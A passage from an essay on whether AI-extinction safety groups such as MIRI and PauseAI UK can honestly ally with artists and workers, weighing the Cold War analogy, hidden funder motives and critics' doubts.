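Some people had urged MIRI to condemn AI art and robotic weapons too, so that it could offer the public a simple message against AI in general. MIRI declined because it does not want to drive away people who enjoy making pictures with AI, or who want the army to have better drones, but who may also want to prevent human extinction. It encourages people to work on other AI problems but asks them not to "package those issues with superintelligence".

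MIRI compares this to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered the other a terrible threat, but they agreed that nuclear war would be a different kind of disaster. They set up a direct line between their capitals and cooperated on treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, while still opposing each other on nearly everything else.

This approach avoids much of the trouble that Barnett and Leicht describe. MIRI doesn't have to campaign for copyright rules it considers irrelevant, and its partners know from the start that they have agreed only on the ban. The Pro-Human AI Declaration took nearly the opposite approach, with 33 principles that gave each kind of signer something to like.

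The disadvantage is that partners get nothing for their own cause. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected a nuclear war to destroy them, so each had an urgent reason to cooperate. An illustrator who considers superintelligence a fantasy has no such reason, and MIRI offers her nothing else, so its coalition can include her only if she first comes to share its fear.

Some safety advocates accept this and think persuasion has to come first. When PauseAI UK announced the joint march, one of them replied that the policies that would help are drastic, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight advanced chips, and that people will support such policies only if they understand what companies are trying to build. On this view, people who want AI slowed because of deepfakes would withdraw their support as soon as they saw the details.

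The filmmakers who supported California's SB 1047 campaigned on catastrophic risk itself, which suggests that MIRI's kind of alliance can work. But a worldwide ban would require much more of its supporters than that bill did.

### Honesty between allies

Alliances with artists can be honest, although Barnett suspected they might be "mildly dishonest" as well as unwise. A campaigner can truthfully tell an illustrator that developers copied her pictures without paying her, and add that he worries more about extinction. Anyone who read the placards in London could see that the marchers had different reasons for being there.

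A safety campaigner would mislead an artist if he let her think that a pause would bring back her clients, or if he hid what he would do when their interests diverged. Suppose a safety donor funds her lawsuit because he hopes it will delay a new model, and the developer then offers her a generous license. She may want to accept, while the donor would prefer that she keep fighting. She needs to know his motive before she takes the money, and the decision to settle has to be hers.

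PauseAI UK is fairly open about its motives. Its published strategy describes job losses and autonomous weapons as important problems in their own right, and also as "a good stepping stone" toward confronting extinction. These can both be true, but a union leader who read this might reasonably ask how long PauseAI would keep talking about jobs after her members had joined.

Pull the Plug has a different problem because, according to its organizers, an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry supports the group. A bartender who risks arrest at a protest cannot tell whether the funder wants what she wants, or would gain if the protest hurt a competitor. The funder may be sincere, and may have good reason to fear for their job.

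### Doubts about the safety groups

Artists and workers also have reasons to be wary of an alliance. In his essay warning against it, Barnett wrote that protecting workers' incomes was not worth giving up a technologically richer world, and he expected most of his readers, who were largely people interested in AI safety, to agree. An illustrator who read that passage would learn that some of her potential allies consider the loss of her career acceptable, provided the AI that replaces her is safe.

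Others think the talk of extinction helps the companies. One person on the London march, sayyesdono, complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that the speakers repeated the industry's own hype by describing AI as a transformative technology that might become superhuman. The marcher called this "the worst possible popular front" because it was so far from how most people encounter AI, and thought it was futile to ask technology companies to behave morally by accepting regulation.

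That criticism is weaker now than in February, because the incidents at OpenAI have made talk of dangerous AI agents seem less like advertising. It still explains why a worker with an ordinary grievance might leave such a march feeling that nobody had talked about it. But Sayyesdono found the crowd more varied than its speakers and thought it showed a real desire for resistance.

The most practical doubt is that the allies may part ways when a pause ends. PauseAI wants training to resume once developers can build powerful AI safely, but a safe model could still do an illustrator's work at almost no cost. After helping to win a delay of several years, she would face the same problem, perhaps without her allies. Safety groups could give her more reason to trust them by backing measures that don't advance their own cause, such as a performer's right to refuse a digital replica or a city worker's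 right to retraining. The filmmakers gave safety groups that kind of support when they backed SB 1047.
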